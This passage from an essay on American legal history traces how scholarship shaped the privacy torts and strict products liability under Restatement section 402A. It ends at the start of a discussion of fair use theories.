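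Justice Andrew Cobb wrote that Warren and Brandeis had argued "ably and forcefully", but after going through their main English cases, he agreed with Parker that none had rested on a right of privacy. Cobb relied mainly on natural law, the idea that people have some rights whether or not a court or legislature has recognised them. He found support in Roman law, William Blackstone's eighteenth-century commentaries and the American and Georgia constitutions. He then quoted several pages of Judge John Gray's dissent in *Roberson* and adopted its reasoning.

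The opinion kept some of the article's reasoning. Cobb thought that judges had strained the rules of property and contract to protect privacy because they did not want to announce anything new, and Warren and Brandeis had read the same cases in much the same way. Gray had compared Roberson's face to an unpublished letter, and they had made a similar comparison. But in the passages that Cobb quoted, the only legal writer Gray cited was Thomas Cooley, whose treatise on torts was the source of the phrase "to be let alone". The Supreme Court of Georgia thus adopted the right that Warren and Brandeis had proposed without adopting their main legal argument for it. It also let Pavesich sue for libel, since anyone who knew that he had no policy would take him for a liar, so he might have recovered something without the new right.

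By then courts had much more writing on the subject to use. Cobb cited notes and articles from several legal periodicals, including an editorial that said *Roberson* "shocks and wounds the ordinary sense of justice of mankind". He also listed articles in five other publications, including the *Yale Law Journal*, that the court had been unable to obtain.

### Slow adoption, and Brandeis on the Supreme Court

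Other states followed slowly. Richards and Solove report that by 1940, fifty years after the article, courts in twelve states had recognised the right and two more states had done so by statute. By 1964, courts in thirty-one states and the District of Columbia had recognised it, and four states had done so by statute. A 2001 survey found that only North Dakota and Wyoming had not recognised any of the privacy torts.

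Most of the early cases concerned photographs in advertisements, although Warren and Brandeis had mainly been worried about the press. Later cases came closer to their concern. In 1927 Kentucky's highest court ruled against a man who had put up a sign announcing that a Dr Morgan owed him $49.67. Four years later a California court let a former prostitute sue over a film about her past, including a murder trial.

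Brandeis joined the US Supreme Court in 1916. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped a bootlegging ring's telephone lines without entering anyone's home or office. The majority held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, because nobody had trespassed. Brandeis dissented and again wrote of a right to be let alone, this time as a right against the government. The website Today in Civil Liberties History, in *Louis Brandeis Co-Authors Pioneering Article, "The Right to Privacy"*, describes the dissent as an expansion of his earlier view. The Court dropped the trespass requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device that agents had attached to the outside of a public telephone booth.

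*Katz* vindicated Brandeis's view of wiretapping after thirty-nine years, but it is weak evidence for the influence of the 1890 article. The majority cited the article only in a footnote, for the point that the general right to be let alone by other people was largely a matter for state law. Decisions between 1928 and 1967 had also weakened *Olmstead*. Brandeis's seat on the Court probably mattered more than the article, because lawyers who wanted to challenge wiretapping had to address *Olmstead* and would find his dissent printed with it. He also did not always side with people who objected to publicity. Richards and Solove note that in 1937 he cited several articles on the privacy tort in a case that resembled the Kentucky one but was decided the other way.

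### Whether the right would have come anyway

People were already complaining about cameras before Warren and Brandeis wrote. Leebron (1991), in *The Right to Privacy's Place in the Intellectual History of Tort Law*, points to a letter headed "The Photograph Nuisance", which *The Nation* printed several months before their article. Its author, apparently a lawyer, wanted a statute against selling people's photographs, or using them in advertisements, without their consent. He also believed the common law already provided a remedy, under the principle that protected private letters. Warren and Brandeis built their case on the same principle.

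Godkin's essay appeared in July 1890. He believed people had a natural right to decide how much the public should know about their private lives, but he thought the only remedy, an imperfect one, was social disapproval of the newspapers that intruded. Courts and legislatures had already protected privacy in particular situations. Palmer, in *Three Milestones in the History of Privacy in the United States*, mentions criminal laws against peeping Toms and bans on opening other people's letters. In 1881 Michigan's supreme court ruled against a doctor who had brought an unqualified young man into the room while a woman gave birth. The court wrote that she had a legal right to "the privacy of her apartment", although it classified the wrong as deceit.

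Bratman (2002), in *Brandeis & Warren's 'The Right to Privacy'*, accepts that public demand was strong but defends the view that Warren and Brandeis's article created the right. He reviewed the opinions from 1891 to 1911 on claims of a right to privacy and found that they "almost invariably" cited and discussed the article, and that those recognising the right relied on it substantially. He argues that the public was a "potent ally" but needed a respected legal voice to change the minds of judges and legislators.

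Bratman's evidence shows that the article became the standard reference for both sides, but not that the judges would have decided differently without it. Parker cited the article but rejected its conclusion, while Cobb accepted the conclusion but relied mostly on other sources.

Foreign law offers a rough test of how much the article mattered. English judges had decided the main cases in it, and England had newspapers and cameras too, yet Palmer wrote in 2011 that English courts still did not recognise invasion of privacy as a tort in its own right. According to the North Carolina Press Association's *Media Law Handbook*, Australia, New Zealand and Canada did not recognise it at common law either, though privacy rights have spread quickly in recent years. The old cases and public irritation were therefore not enough by themselves to establish the tort. But France protected privacy without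 the article. In 1858 a Paris court ordered the seizure and destruction of drawings of the actress Rachel on her deathbed, and Warren and Brandeis pointed out that French law already recognised the right.

The comparison with England suggests that the article made some difference, but it is imperfect, because English lawyers could also read the *Harvard Law Review* and the United States had dozens of state high courts, any of which could go first. The ban on using people's faces in advertisements would probably have come without the article, since the letter in *The Nation* had proposed one and New York's legislature acted within about a year of *Roberson*. The broader right that later covered unpaid debts and films about people's pasts probably owed more to Warren and Brandeis, because few others had argued for a single right against the whole world.

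Later praise for the article is less useful as evidence. The law professor Roscoe Pound wrote in 1916 that it did "nothing less than add a chapter to our law", but he was writing to the senator whose subcommittee was considering Brandeis's nomination to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Supreme Court of Georgia wrote in *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* that Warren and Brandeis had "fathered" the tort and that *Pavesich* had "birthed" it, but that was in the 1970s, nearly seventy years after *Pavesich*.

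Prosser did much to establish the standard story. He repeatedly called the article "the outstanding example of the influence of legal periodicals" on American law. He also believed that Warren had been angry about press coverage of his daughter's wedding, but she was about six years old at the time. Leebron notes that Prosser also wrongly implied that the Manola case came after the article, which would make the case an early result of the article rather than one of its causes.

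Warren's motive is uncertain. In 1905 Brandeis recalled his partner's "deep-seated abhorrence of the invasions of social privacy". *About Ned*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, suggests that Warren wanted to protect his gay brother from exposure, but the evidence is circumstantial. Warren's motive does little to explain why judges accepted the right.

### Prosser's four torts

Prosser wrote about privacy for three decades. His 1941 treatise covered it in a few pages among the miscellaneous topics at the end and divided the cases into three kinds. He added a fourth in lectures in 1953. His 1960 article, *Privacy*, drew on more than three hundred cases and argued that the supposed single right was four torts with almost nothing in common except the name.

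| Tort | What the defendant does | Example | Section of the second Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Pries into someone's private space or affairs | A landlord hides a listening device in his tenants' bedroom | 652B |
| Appropriation | Uses someone's name or likeness for gain | The insurance advertisement in *Pavesich* | 652C |
| Public disclosure of private facts | Publicises embarrassing truths | The film about a former prostitute | 652D |
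| False light | Gives the public a false impression of someone, even if it does not damage the person's reputation | An advertisement attributes to someone opinions that he does not hold | 652E |

Prosser made the list because he thought judges were creating new liability without noticing that they had dropped the safeguards of older torts. Someone suing for libel, for example, faced the defence of truth and sometimes had to prove financial loss. If the same person could sue for invasion of privacy over a harmless or even flattering falsehood, those safeguards would do little to protect the press. Prosser ended the article by asking "where, if anywhere, we are to call a halt".

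Prosser was in an unusually good position to get his list of four privacy torts adopted. He wrote the leading treatise on torts and a leading casebook, and as the reporter, or chief drafter, of the second Restatement of Torts, he put the four torts into the draft. The privacy part was complete by 1967, and the American Law Institute published it with few changes in 1977, five years after his death.

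Courts and Prosser's books also reinforced each other. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), the case about the landlord and the listening device, the New Hampshire Supreme Court adopted the four categories from the new edition of Prosser's treatise. Prosser then cited *Hamberger* in the 1967 edition of his casebook as judicial authority for the categories. Richards and Solove regard this circularity as typical of his method. They say, based on their familiarity with several hundred cases rather than a count, that the overwhelming majority of courts have since taken the wording of the torts from the Restatement or Prosser's other works. This is still stronger evidence of influence than the citations of Warren and Brandeis, because these courts adopted specific definitions.

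False light is the clearest sign that Prosser, who claimed only to classify existing torts, added something of his own. Clark Kelso, a law professor who reviewed the cases Prosser had cited for it, concluded that the tort "existed only in Prosser's mind". He argued that nearly all of those cases could have come out the same way under other rules. Kelso found only two decisions in which a state appeal court had upheld a judgment for the plaintiff on the basis of false light alone.

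### Legitimacy at the price of change

Richards and Solove think that Prosser both helped and harmed privacy law. Before him, privacy was a minor subject, and it was unclear whether the tort would survive on its own. He gave it a chapter in the books that students and lawyers used, and definitions that judges could apply without deciding what privacy was. But he also replaced a general principle, which courts could extend to new problems, with four narrow categories. By their count, at least four new torts appeared in the fifty years after Warren and Brandeis's article, and none after Prosser's death.

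The categories fit computerised data badly. Suppose a pharmacy sells an advertising company a list of customers who have bought pregnancy tests. A claim for intrusion would probably fail because the customers gave the pharmacy the information. There is no public disclosure because the pharmacy has told only one company. The list is accurate, which rules out false light, and there is no appropriation because the pharmacy has not used anyone's name or face to promote its own goods. A court working from Warren and Brandeis's general principle would at least have had to ask whether the sale violated the customers' right to decide who knew about their private lives.

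The before-and-after count is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how Prosser later classified the cases. Courts before 1941 thought they were applying one right, not creating separate torts, and Prosser divided their decisions into four. If he had divided them into seven, the earlier period would look even more inventive.

Free speech law is another possible reason for the lack of growth. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits state libel law. In 1967 it extended that limit to false light claims, requiring a family suing a magazine to prove that the publisher knew the story was false or was reckless about its truth. In 1975 it ruled that Georgia could not make a broadcaster pay for disclosing truthful information from public court records. These decisions would have restricted the torts most relevant to the press whatever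 categories Prosser had chosen. They explain less well why courts did so little about companies that collect data and never publish it, a problem that legislatures later took up.

Prosser's omissions may also have mattered. Richards and Solove point out that he treated breach of confidence as unrelated to privacy, although it was one of the doctrines Warren and Brandeis had started from. English courts, which never adopted Prosser's list, kept developing breach of confidence. By 2004, according to Palmer, they had turned it into a claim for "misuse of private information". That claim did not solve the problem of commercial databases either, but it shows that courts could adapt the old cases when they did not have to fit each new complaint into one of four torts.

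American courts have mostly chosen from Prosser's list instead of adding to it. When Minnesota's supreme court recognised a right to privacy in 1998, it accepted three of the torts and rejected the fourth, false light, because it overlapped with defamation and threatened free speech. Prosser had raised both objections in 1960, and Richards and Solove note that the court did not realise it was repeating him.

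## Strict products liability: an academic consensus written into a Restatement

In 1960, the year he published his article on privacy, Prosser argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that consumers injured by defective products should be able to recover from the manufacturer without proving negligence. As chief drafter of the second Restatement of Torts, he put that rule into section 402A, which the American Law Institute approved in 1964 and published in 1965. About forty states adopted it within a decade. By then most torts scholars favoured such a rule. Since the 1980s, historians have argued about how much of the change the professors caused.

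### Privity, warranty and negligence

Around 1900, a person injured by a product could sue in contract or in negligence. *Sailing Under False Colors* (Ausness 2018) explains that contract law read into sales an implied warranty, a promise that the goods were reasonably fit and safe for their ordinary purposes. Unlike in negligence, a seller who broke this promise had to pay damages even if it had been careful. But the promise generally applied only between a seller and a buyer who had dealt with each other, a relationship called privity of contract, and the seller could disclaim it in the small print. If a man bought a stove from a shop, his wife had no warranty from the shop or the factory.

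Judges required privity in negligence suits as well. They relied on *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English case in which a mail coach broke down and threw its driver from his seat. The court dismissed the driver's claim against the contractor who had supplied the coach because the two men had no contract with each other. The American exception for products dangerous to life went back to *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), which CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law* reprints. A sick woman took medicine from a jar that was labelled as extract of dandelion but contained belladonna, a poison. The man who had labelled the jar was liable to her even though her husband had bought the medicine from a local druggist.

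Mass production made the privity requirement harder to defend, because factories sold to dealers and dealers sold to the public. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wheel collapsed on a new Buick that the owner had bought from a dealer, and the car went into a ditch. Buick claimed that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. Benjamin Cardozo, then on New York's highest court, pointed out that the dealer was the one person who would almost certainly not use the car. He relied on the belladonna case but read its exception so broadly that, as Ursin (2013) notes in *Holmes, Cardozo, and the Legal Realists*, it was on its way to becoming the rule for all products.

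Two recent studies complicate this story. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, finds that American courts between 1850 and 1916 routinely ignored or rejected privity arguments and held producers liable for negligence. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, finds that New York's intermediate courts struggled with *MacPherson* for decades afterwards. The textbooks probably overstate how reliable a defence privity was before 1916 and how quickly it faded afterwards. Privity still mattered in some cases in the 1890s, including that of the widow of the Missouri farmhand killed by a threshing machine.

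Even without the privity requirement, a consumer who sued for negligence had to show that somebody in a distant factory had been careless, which often required expert witnesses. Any carelessness by the consumer could defeat the claim. Courts made negligence easier to prove with the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it.

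### Traynor's concurrence in *Escola*

Soda bottles tested that doctrine more than any other product. A student note in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, *The Applicability of the Doctrine of Res Ipsa Loquitur*, described a considerable rise in lawsuits over bursting bottles. The plaintiffs usually had no privity with the bottler and no warranty from it, and the explosion had often destroyed the evidence.

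Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when the fourth broke in her hand and cut it deeply. A colleague threw away the pieces. Escola's lawyers told the trial court that they could not show a specific act of negligence and relied entirely on *res ipsa loquitur*. The jury awarded her $2,900, according to a chapter on the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*.

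In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Chief Justice Gibson's majority opinion upheld the award. An engineer had testified that the glass maker tested about one new bottle in 600 at nine times the normal pressure, and that such tests were "pretty near" infallible. The bottler refilled used bottles without repeating the tests. Gibson reasoned that the explosion came from either too much gas or flawed glass, and that proper care would ordinarily have prevented both. The bottler had shown that it took considerable precautions, but the jury could find them insufficient.

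In an opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but objected to this reasoning. He wrote that if a jury could find a company negligent even after it had proved it took care, the courts were already imposing liability without negligence and should do so openly.

He gave several reasons for the change. A manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, whereas the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. Buyers once knew the craftsman and could inspect his goods, but mass production had ended that relationship and advertising had taught them to trust brand names. Traynor also pointed out that the manufacturer could already be held liable indirectly. An injured customer could recover from the shop under its warranty without proving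 fault, and the shop could then recover from its supplier. A direct claim against the manufacturer would avoid the extra lawsuits.

Traynor cited legal scholarship heavily in his concurrence, including Prosser's treatise and articles, a 1914 article by Roscoe Pound, and work by the sales law expert Karl Llewellyn and the torts scholars Francis Bohlen and Lester Feezer. He did not cite Fleming James or Friedrich Kessler, the two Yale professors whom historians later gave much of the credit for strict liability.

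### The theory of enterprise liability

Traynor's argument about insurance belonged to a wider theory, enterprise liability. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, reduces it to two propositions: an activity should bear the costs of the accidents characteristic of it, and those who benefit from the activity should share them. Suppose a bottler sells ten million bottles a year and ten explode, each causing a loss of $2,900, the same as Escola's. The bottler could cover the $29,000 total by charging about three-tenths of a cent more per bottle. Under negligence law, the ten injured people might each bear their own loss.

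The theory began with compensation for injured factory workers. In 1910, New York passed a workers' compensation law that made employers pay for injuries on the job without proof of fault. The state's highest court struck it down the next year, the voters amended the constitution, and the legislature passed a new version. Keating describes a 1914 article in which the law professor Jeremiah Smith predicted that these statutes would unsettle the rest of tort law, because it was hard to explain why a worker should recover without proving fault when a passer-by hurt by the same machine could not. According to Ursin, the proposals that Llewellyn and the torts scholar Leon Green made around 1930 also grew out of workers' compensation laws.

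James, who wrote from the 1930s onwards, pushed the insurance argument furthest. He thought the fault system did little to prevent accidents and that large companies should usually bear the losses because they could spread them through prices. According to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025), James became more useful to lawyers when he stopped writing attacks on negligence and, with Fowler Harper, published a three-volume treatise in 1956. The treatise collected a huge number of cases that made exceptions to the fault requirement and added short passages on spreading losses, so lawyers who wanted strict liability could find precedents and reasons together.

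Kessler, who had emigrated from Germany in 1934, came to the subject through contract law. He feared that large firms were using standard forms to govern their customers. In a 1943 article he called these forms contracts of adhesion, because the company wrote every term and the customer could only accept them or go without. Since a disclaimer in such a form was not a real bargain, he saw no reason for judges to treat it as one. Kessler wanted courts to repair contract law, but his criticism helped convince them to move injury claims out of it altogether.

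### *Henningsen*, *Greenman* and section 402A

The New Jersey Supreme Court decided *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* in 1960. A new car had veered off the road into a brick wall and injured the buyer's wife. She had no contract with the dealer or the manufacturer, and the standard sales form disclaimed liability for injuries. The court refused to enforce the privity requirement or the disclaimer and allowed her to recover under an implied warranty. Pushaw reports that the court relied heavily on Kessler and also cited James.

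Prosser's *The Assault Upon the Citadel*, published at almost the same time, predicted that courts would eventually hold manufacturers strictly liable to consumers. *Henningsen* caused a sensation by seeming to confirm this at once. But the New Jersey court had worked independently of Prosser, so the decision is evidence of Kessler's influence rather than Prosser's.

California followed three years later. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combination saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. He was later using it as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which argued on appeal that Greenman had waited too long to give notice of a breach of warranty.

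In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, rejected that argument and quoted Prosser's article, which called the notice rule "a booby-trap for the unwary". That was enough to uphold the verdict, but he also announced that a manufacturer was strictly liable in tort for a defective product that injures someone. For the reasons behind the rule, he referred readers to earlier cases, Harper and James's treatise, Prosser's article and his own concurrence in *Escola*.

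| Opinion | Basis of liability | Legal writing cited |
|---|---|---|
| *Escola* majority (1944) | Negligence, inferred from the explosion | Prosser's treatise; Shearman and Redfield on negligence |
| *Escola* concurrence (1944) | Strict liability | Prosser, Llewellyn, Bohlen, Feezer, Pound and others |
| *Henningsen* (1960) | Implied warranty without privity | Mainly Kessler; also James |
| *Greenman* (1963) | Strict liability in tort | Prosser's 1960 article; Harper and James |

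Traynor's rule in *Greenman* is almost word for word the one he had proposed in 1944. Both versions cover an article that a manufacturer puts on the market "knowing that it is to be used without inspection" and that "proves to have a defect". Judged by its wording, California's rule came from one of the state's own judges, though Prosser and James supplied scholarly support for it.

In 1961 and 1962, Prosser's drafts of section 402A for the American Law Institute covered only food and products for intimate bodily use, such as hair dye. By 1964 they covered all products. Under the section, a business that sells "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if "the seller has exercised all possible care" and has no contract with the injured person. Scholars were still rereading this language in 2026,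 with AI in mind.

Prosser told the institute that courts were already moving rapidly in this direction and listed forty cases in support. Nobody seems to have checked them for twenty years. George Priest, who also taught on Manne's economics course, then did so for an article published in 1985. Pushaw gives his results:

- Three cases clearly adopted strict liability for products: *Henningsen*, *Greenman* and a New York decision of 1963.
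- Five possibly did.
- Thirty-two did not. In these, the courts had relaxed the privity requirement and let the consumer recover for negligence or breach of an implied warranty.

Priest concluded that Prosser had wildly exaggerated the trend and had written the professors' own consensus into the Restatement. The figures count against Prosser, because a Restatement may depart from the majority rule only if it does so openly. But he invented less than they suggest. Liability under an implied warranty was already strict, because the seller's care was no defence. A court that dropped the privity requirement in a warranty case had therefore adopted most of the rule in section 402A, even if it called the claim a contract. Traynor had made the same point openly in *Greenman*, where he listed fourteen decisions on products from tyres to a skirt and said they had usually rested on warranty.

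State courts adopted the section quickly. According to Pushaw's account of Priest's figures, fourteen states had done so within three years, and Pushaw puts the number after ten years at forty-one. The American privity rule had taken much longer to disappear, and the privacy tort had spread far more slowly.

### Whether the professors caused it

Priest argued that ideas drove this change. He wrote that almost all legal academics supported enterprise liability by the mid-1950s, and that the courts put it into practice in the early 1960s. Pushaw, who calls Priest a friend and mentor of forty years, has defended this account against its critics, but he agrees with them that Traynor had the greatest practical influence on judges' adoption of the rule.

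Traynor's 1944 opinion in *Escola* complicates Priest's account because it set out most of the theory of strict liability before the consensus existed. Rabin (1996), in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, considers Priest's concentration on James and Kessler too narrow, partly because neither of them wrote about giving manufacturers a reason to make safer products, as Traynor had. Priest also credited James with coining the term "strict liability" in 1955, but Traynor had used it repeatedly in *Escola*. Scholars still played a part in creating the rule, since Traynor had been a law professor himself and cited many others. But this history suggests that James and Kessler mattered less to the rule's invention than to its acceptance.

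The votes in the two California cases support that view. In 1944 Gibson and another judge, Schauer, based Escola's award on negligence. In 1963 both joined Traynor's opinion adopting the rule they had not adopted in *Escola*. By then James's treatise, Prosser's article, *Henningsen* and a series of warranty decisions had appeared. Traynor cited all of them, so one can't tell from the opinion which changed his colleagues' minds.

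#### Lawyers and exploding bottles

The economists Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey credit the plaintiffs' lawyers, who typically take a share of whatever the client wins and so gain from rules that make claims easier. Their national association was founded in 1946 and added a group for products cases in 1950. In the 1960s it ran a large exchange through which members shared recent cases, tactics and the names of expert witnesses. In *Exploding Bottles*, an example of this sharing, a Cleveland trial lawyer takes other lawyers through a bottling plant, beginning with the dirty returned bottles, and prepares them for the defences they will meet.

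Kyle Graham, the historian of early car cases, makes a related argument from the huge number of exploding-bottle cases that courts heard between the 1940s and 1960s. A judge who had repeatedly watched juries infer negligence from broken glass might well decide, as Traynor had argued in *Escola*, that strict liability would reach the same results with less pretence.

Pushaw answers that lawyers borrowed their arguments from professors. The two California cases partly support him. Escola's lawyers relied on inferred negligence at trial, and Greenman's sued for negligence and breach of warranty. Traynor supplied the theory of strict liability in tort in both cases. Organised lawyers are a better explanation for how section 402A spread, since courts could adopt it only when somebody brought a suitable case. But the lawyers had an equally strong motive to win under warranty law, so their interests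 cannot explain why this rule prevailed.

#### Politics, economics and gradual change

Gary Schwartz, a torts scholar, thought Priest had mistaken the last step of a gradual process for a sudden change. In his account, public policy increasingly favoured workers and consumers over large companies from the New Deal of the 1930s to the liberal Supreme Court of the 1960s. Judges gradually made negligence easier to prove, case by case, before they adopted strict liability. The warranty cases fit this account. According to Ausness, courts dropped the privity requirement for food and drink from 1913, for soap and hair dye in the 1950s, and then for cinder blocks and electric cable.

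Pushaw replies that slow trends cannot explain a sudden change. If sympathy for consumers had been enough, courts would have adopted strict liability in 1938 or 1952. He also asks why liberal judges did not take up other novel ideas of the period, such as critical legal studies, but that is a poor example because this left-wing movement in legal theory did not start until the 1970s. Judges did change other parts of tort law. Marquette Lawyer (2022) lists strict products liability beside the abolition of rules that had protected charities, governments and family members from lawsuits. No theory about manufacturers can account for those changes, so a general shift in judges' attitudes probably also explains some of the adoption of strict products liability.

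Pushaw's argument about timing works better against William Landes and Richard Posner. They regard strict liability as an efficient response to urban life and complex factory goods, which buyers could no longer assess for themselves. Those conditions had existed since the late nineteenth century, so they do not explain why courts acted in the 1960s. If Lahav is right that manufacturers had long been liable to strangers for negligence, the law of 1960 was less hostile to consumers than Prosser suggested. But the courts she describes still required proof of negligence, a requirement that section 402A removed.

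Graham's five holdout states, which offer the best comparison, never adopted strict liability in tort for products, but they widened their warranty rules until injured consumers could recover in much the same circumstances. This suggests that most American consumers would have gained similar protection without section 402A, though more slowly and with more variation between states. The section probably determined the form the law took, which was a single tort rule for every product, in language that any state court could copy. It also gave the rule the backing of the American Law Institute, a conservative institution that judges in 1966 could follow even if they might have hesitated to follow Traynor or a Yale professor.

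### A rule that outgrew its drafters

The courts that adopted section 402A soon applied it to disputes its drafters had barely considered. Products can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. The third kind of defect is the lack of an adequate warning. Section 402A uses only the word "defective", and its official comments, written mostly by Prosser, do not separate the three.

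In a second article, published in 1989, Priest argued that the drafters meant the section to cover manufacturing defects and leave the rest to negligence. Of the 54 examples he counted in the comments, 51 concerned manufacturing defects, nearly all in food or products for bodily use. On his account, the drafters wanted a modest reform that would remove some technical obstacles for people with such claims, most of whom were already winning. This would also explain why lawyers for corporate defendants raised no serious objection.

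Green (2009), in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements*, disagrees. He thinks the drafters had in mind products that plainly failed, whatever the cause, and were not sorting defects into types. If a gun goes off while its owner is holding it and nobody has touched the trigger, the gun is defective, whether the fault lay in its design or its manufacture. The examples are mostly manufacturing defects, he argues, because most of the earlier cases involved such defects.

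The California decisions fit Green's account better. Pushaw classes the defect in the *Greenman* lathe as a manufacturing defect, but the opinion refers to "a defect in design and manufacture". Greenman's experts had testified that the set screws were inadequate and that there were better ways to fasten the parts, which sounds like a criticism of the design. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.*, a later case about a Ford whose brakes had failed, the Supreme Court of California also left open whether the fault lay in design, manufacture, assembly or adjustment. Pushaw himself concludes that nobody can settle definitively what the drafters intended.

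Green and Priest agree that the drafters did not expect courts to use section 402A to decide how safe a design ought to be. Almost any durable product could be made safer at some cost. Green observes that manufacturers could have prevented nearly all of the 40,000 annual deaths on American roads at the time by building cars like tanks. The section gives no method for deciding how much safety is enough.

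Judges tried two tests for defective design. One came from the Restatement's comments, which described an unreasonably dangerous product as more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Priest thought Prosser had written this as a limit on liability, so that a drinker could not sue a distiller merely because whisky is intoxicating, but courts used it to decide whether a design was defective. The test works badly for complicated machines, since few drivers have a definite expectation of how a fuel tank should behave in a collision at fifty miles an hour.

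The other method came from John Wade, a torts professor who had advised on section 402A and later succeeded Prosser as chief drafter. Wade's risk-utility test uses a list of factors to weigh a product's dangers against its usefulness. Priest objected that Wade weighed the usefulness of the whole product instead of asking what else the manufacturer could have done. For example, a lathe may be worth hundreds of dollars to its owner and carry an expected injury cost of only a few dollars. On Priest's reading, it would pass Wade's test even if a better screw costing pennies would have prevented most of the injuries.

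Courts extended the duty to warn in a similar way. The Restatement's comment on warnings gave examples only of unavoidably dangerous products, such as medicines with side effects, and allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume people would read it. In the 1970s many courts imposed a general duty to warn, and some presumed that a missing warning had caused the injury. Many also stopped accepting the consumer's carelessness as a defence.

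These extensions probably mattered more to manufacturers than section 402A as its drafters understood it. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (1991) found that liability insurance premiums rose in the 1960s but grew most in the 1970s, which suggests that the later rulings on defects and warnings were the main cause. Priest attributed these rulings, too, to enterprise liability theory, but Schwartz thought they were really negligence rulings. According to Keating's *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability* (2017), Schwartz regarded the risk-utility test as an aggressive use of ordinary negligence reasoning. His view is the more convincing one on design, because a judge who asks whether a danger was worth its benefits is asking much the same question as in a negligence case.

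### The 1998 Restatement and one failed lathe

The American Law Institute largely accepted this in 1998, when it published a separate products liability part of the third Restatement. It kept strict liability for manufacturing defects. For design defects, it required the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. The jury then compares the risks that the alternative would remove with the costs it would add. Green calls this a form of negligence balancing.

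Greenman's accident can illustrate the change, with his $65,000 verdict as the cost of an injury and invented figures for the rest. Suppose the Shopsmith's screws give each machine a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, an expected loss of $6.50. A better fastening would reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000 and the expected loss to $1.30, saving $5.20 per machine. A reasonable manufacturer would use the better fastening if it cost $2 per machine, but might not if it cost $8.

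| What went wrong | Negligence | Section 402A, where the court asks what consumers expect | 1998 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine has a cracked screw that careful inspection missed | The maker wins, unless the jury infers carelessness anyway | The maker pays | The maker pays |
| Every machine has weak screws; a better fastening costs $2 | The maker pays | The maker pays | The maker pays |
| Every machine has weak screws; a better fastening costs $8 | The maker wins | The maker probably pays, since no one expects a lathe to throw wood at them | The maker wins |

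The 1998 rule changes the result under section 402A only in the last row, but it also makes the case in the second row harder to win. Greenman would need an engineer to design the better fastening and estimate its cost. He had such experts in the 1950s, with $65,000 at stake, but someone with a broken wrist might not find it worth hiring one. Under the third Restatement, a jury can still infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, without proof of an alternative design, which should cover Green's gun.

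Some professors were furious. Frank Vandall accused the institute of a "radical restructuring" of the law, and Ellen Wertheimer argued that it had abandoned the strict liability of section 402A. They and others complained that most courts had never required an alternative design, and that the drafters had presented their own preference as the state of the law. Priest had made a similar complaint about Prosser.

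Priest's history had become part of the dispute. If section 402A was meant to cover only manufacturing defects, as Priest argued, then applying negligence to designs restored the original plan and took nothing away from consumers. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the chief drafters of the 1998 Restatement, relied on Priest's account in an article that year. Twerski later disavowed the claim, according to Green.

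States have adopted the 1998 design rule less readily than they adopted section 402A. Wisconsin's legislature borrowed from it in a statute on product defects. The State Bar of Wisconsin reports that the state's courts read the statute as a mixture of the two Restatements, so a jury in a design case may still have to consider what an ordinary consumer would have expected.

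## Copyright fair use: two articles that supplied the courts' test

Two ideas about when copying is fair went directly from law reviews to the Supreme Court. Copyright had no Restatement in the 1980s and 1990s, whereas strict products liability had reached most courts through one. In 1982 the law professor Wendy Gordon argued that courts should excuse copying when the market for permission has failed, and the Supreme Court drew on her article in 1985 to restrict fair use. In 1990 Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in New York, argued that courts should ask whether the copying was "transformative", and the Supreme Court adopted his test in 1994.

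Fair use is the American defence that permits some copying of copyrighted work without permission. Judges created it, and most accounts trace it to an 1841 decision by Justice Joseph Story. Congress put it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976, which requires courts to consider at least four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
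- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount and importance of the part used, compared with the whole work
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Congress did not say how much weight each factor should get. A critic who prints a whole poem to attack it and a publisher who prints it in an anthology both copy the entire work, and both may be paid. Judges needed another principle to distinguish these uses. *Making Sense of Fair Use* (Netanel, 2011) collects complaints that judges had no such principle, including law professor Lawrence Lessig's remark that fair use amounts to "the right to hire a lawyer".

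### Gordon and the video recorder

Gordon wrote *Fair Use as Market Failure* while film studios were suing Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. According to Netanel's summary, she thought defendants should have to prove both that the cost of arranging a licence was an insurmountable obstacle and that their use brought a public benefit greater than the harm to the copyright owner.

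Suppose a viewer in 1982 would pay 50 cents to tape a programme and watch it the next day, and the studio would accept 10 cents. Both would gain from a deal, but if finding the right person at the studio and agreeing on terms costs $5, they won't make one. Fair use lets the viewer tape the programme anyway, so the viewer gains 50 cents of benefit and the studio loses at most 10 cents. If someone invents a way to collect the 10 cents automatically, this justification for fair use no longer applies.

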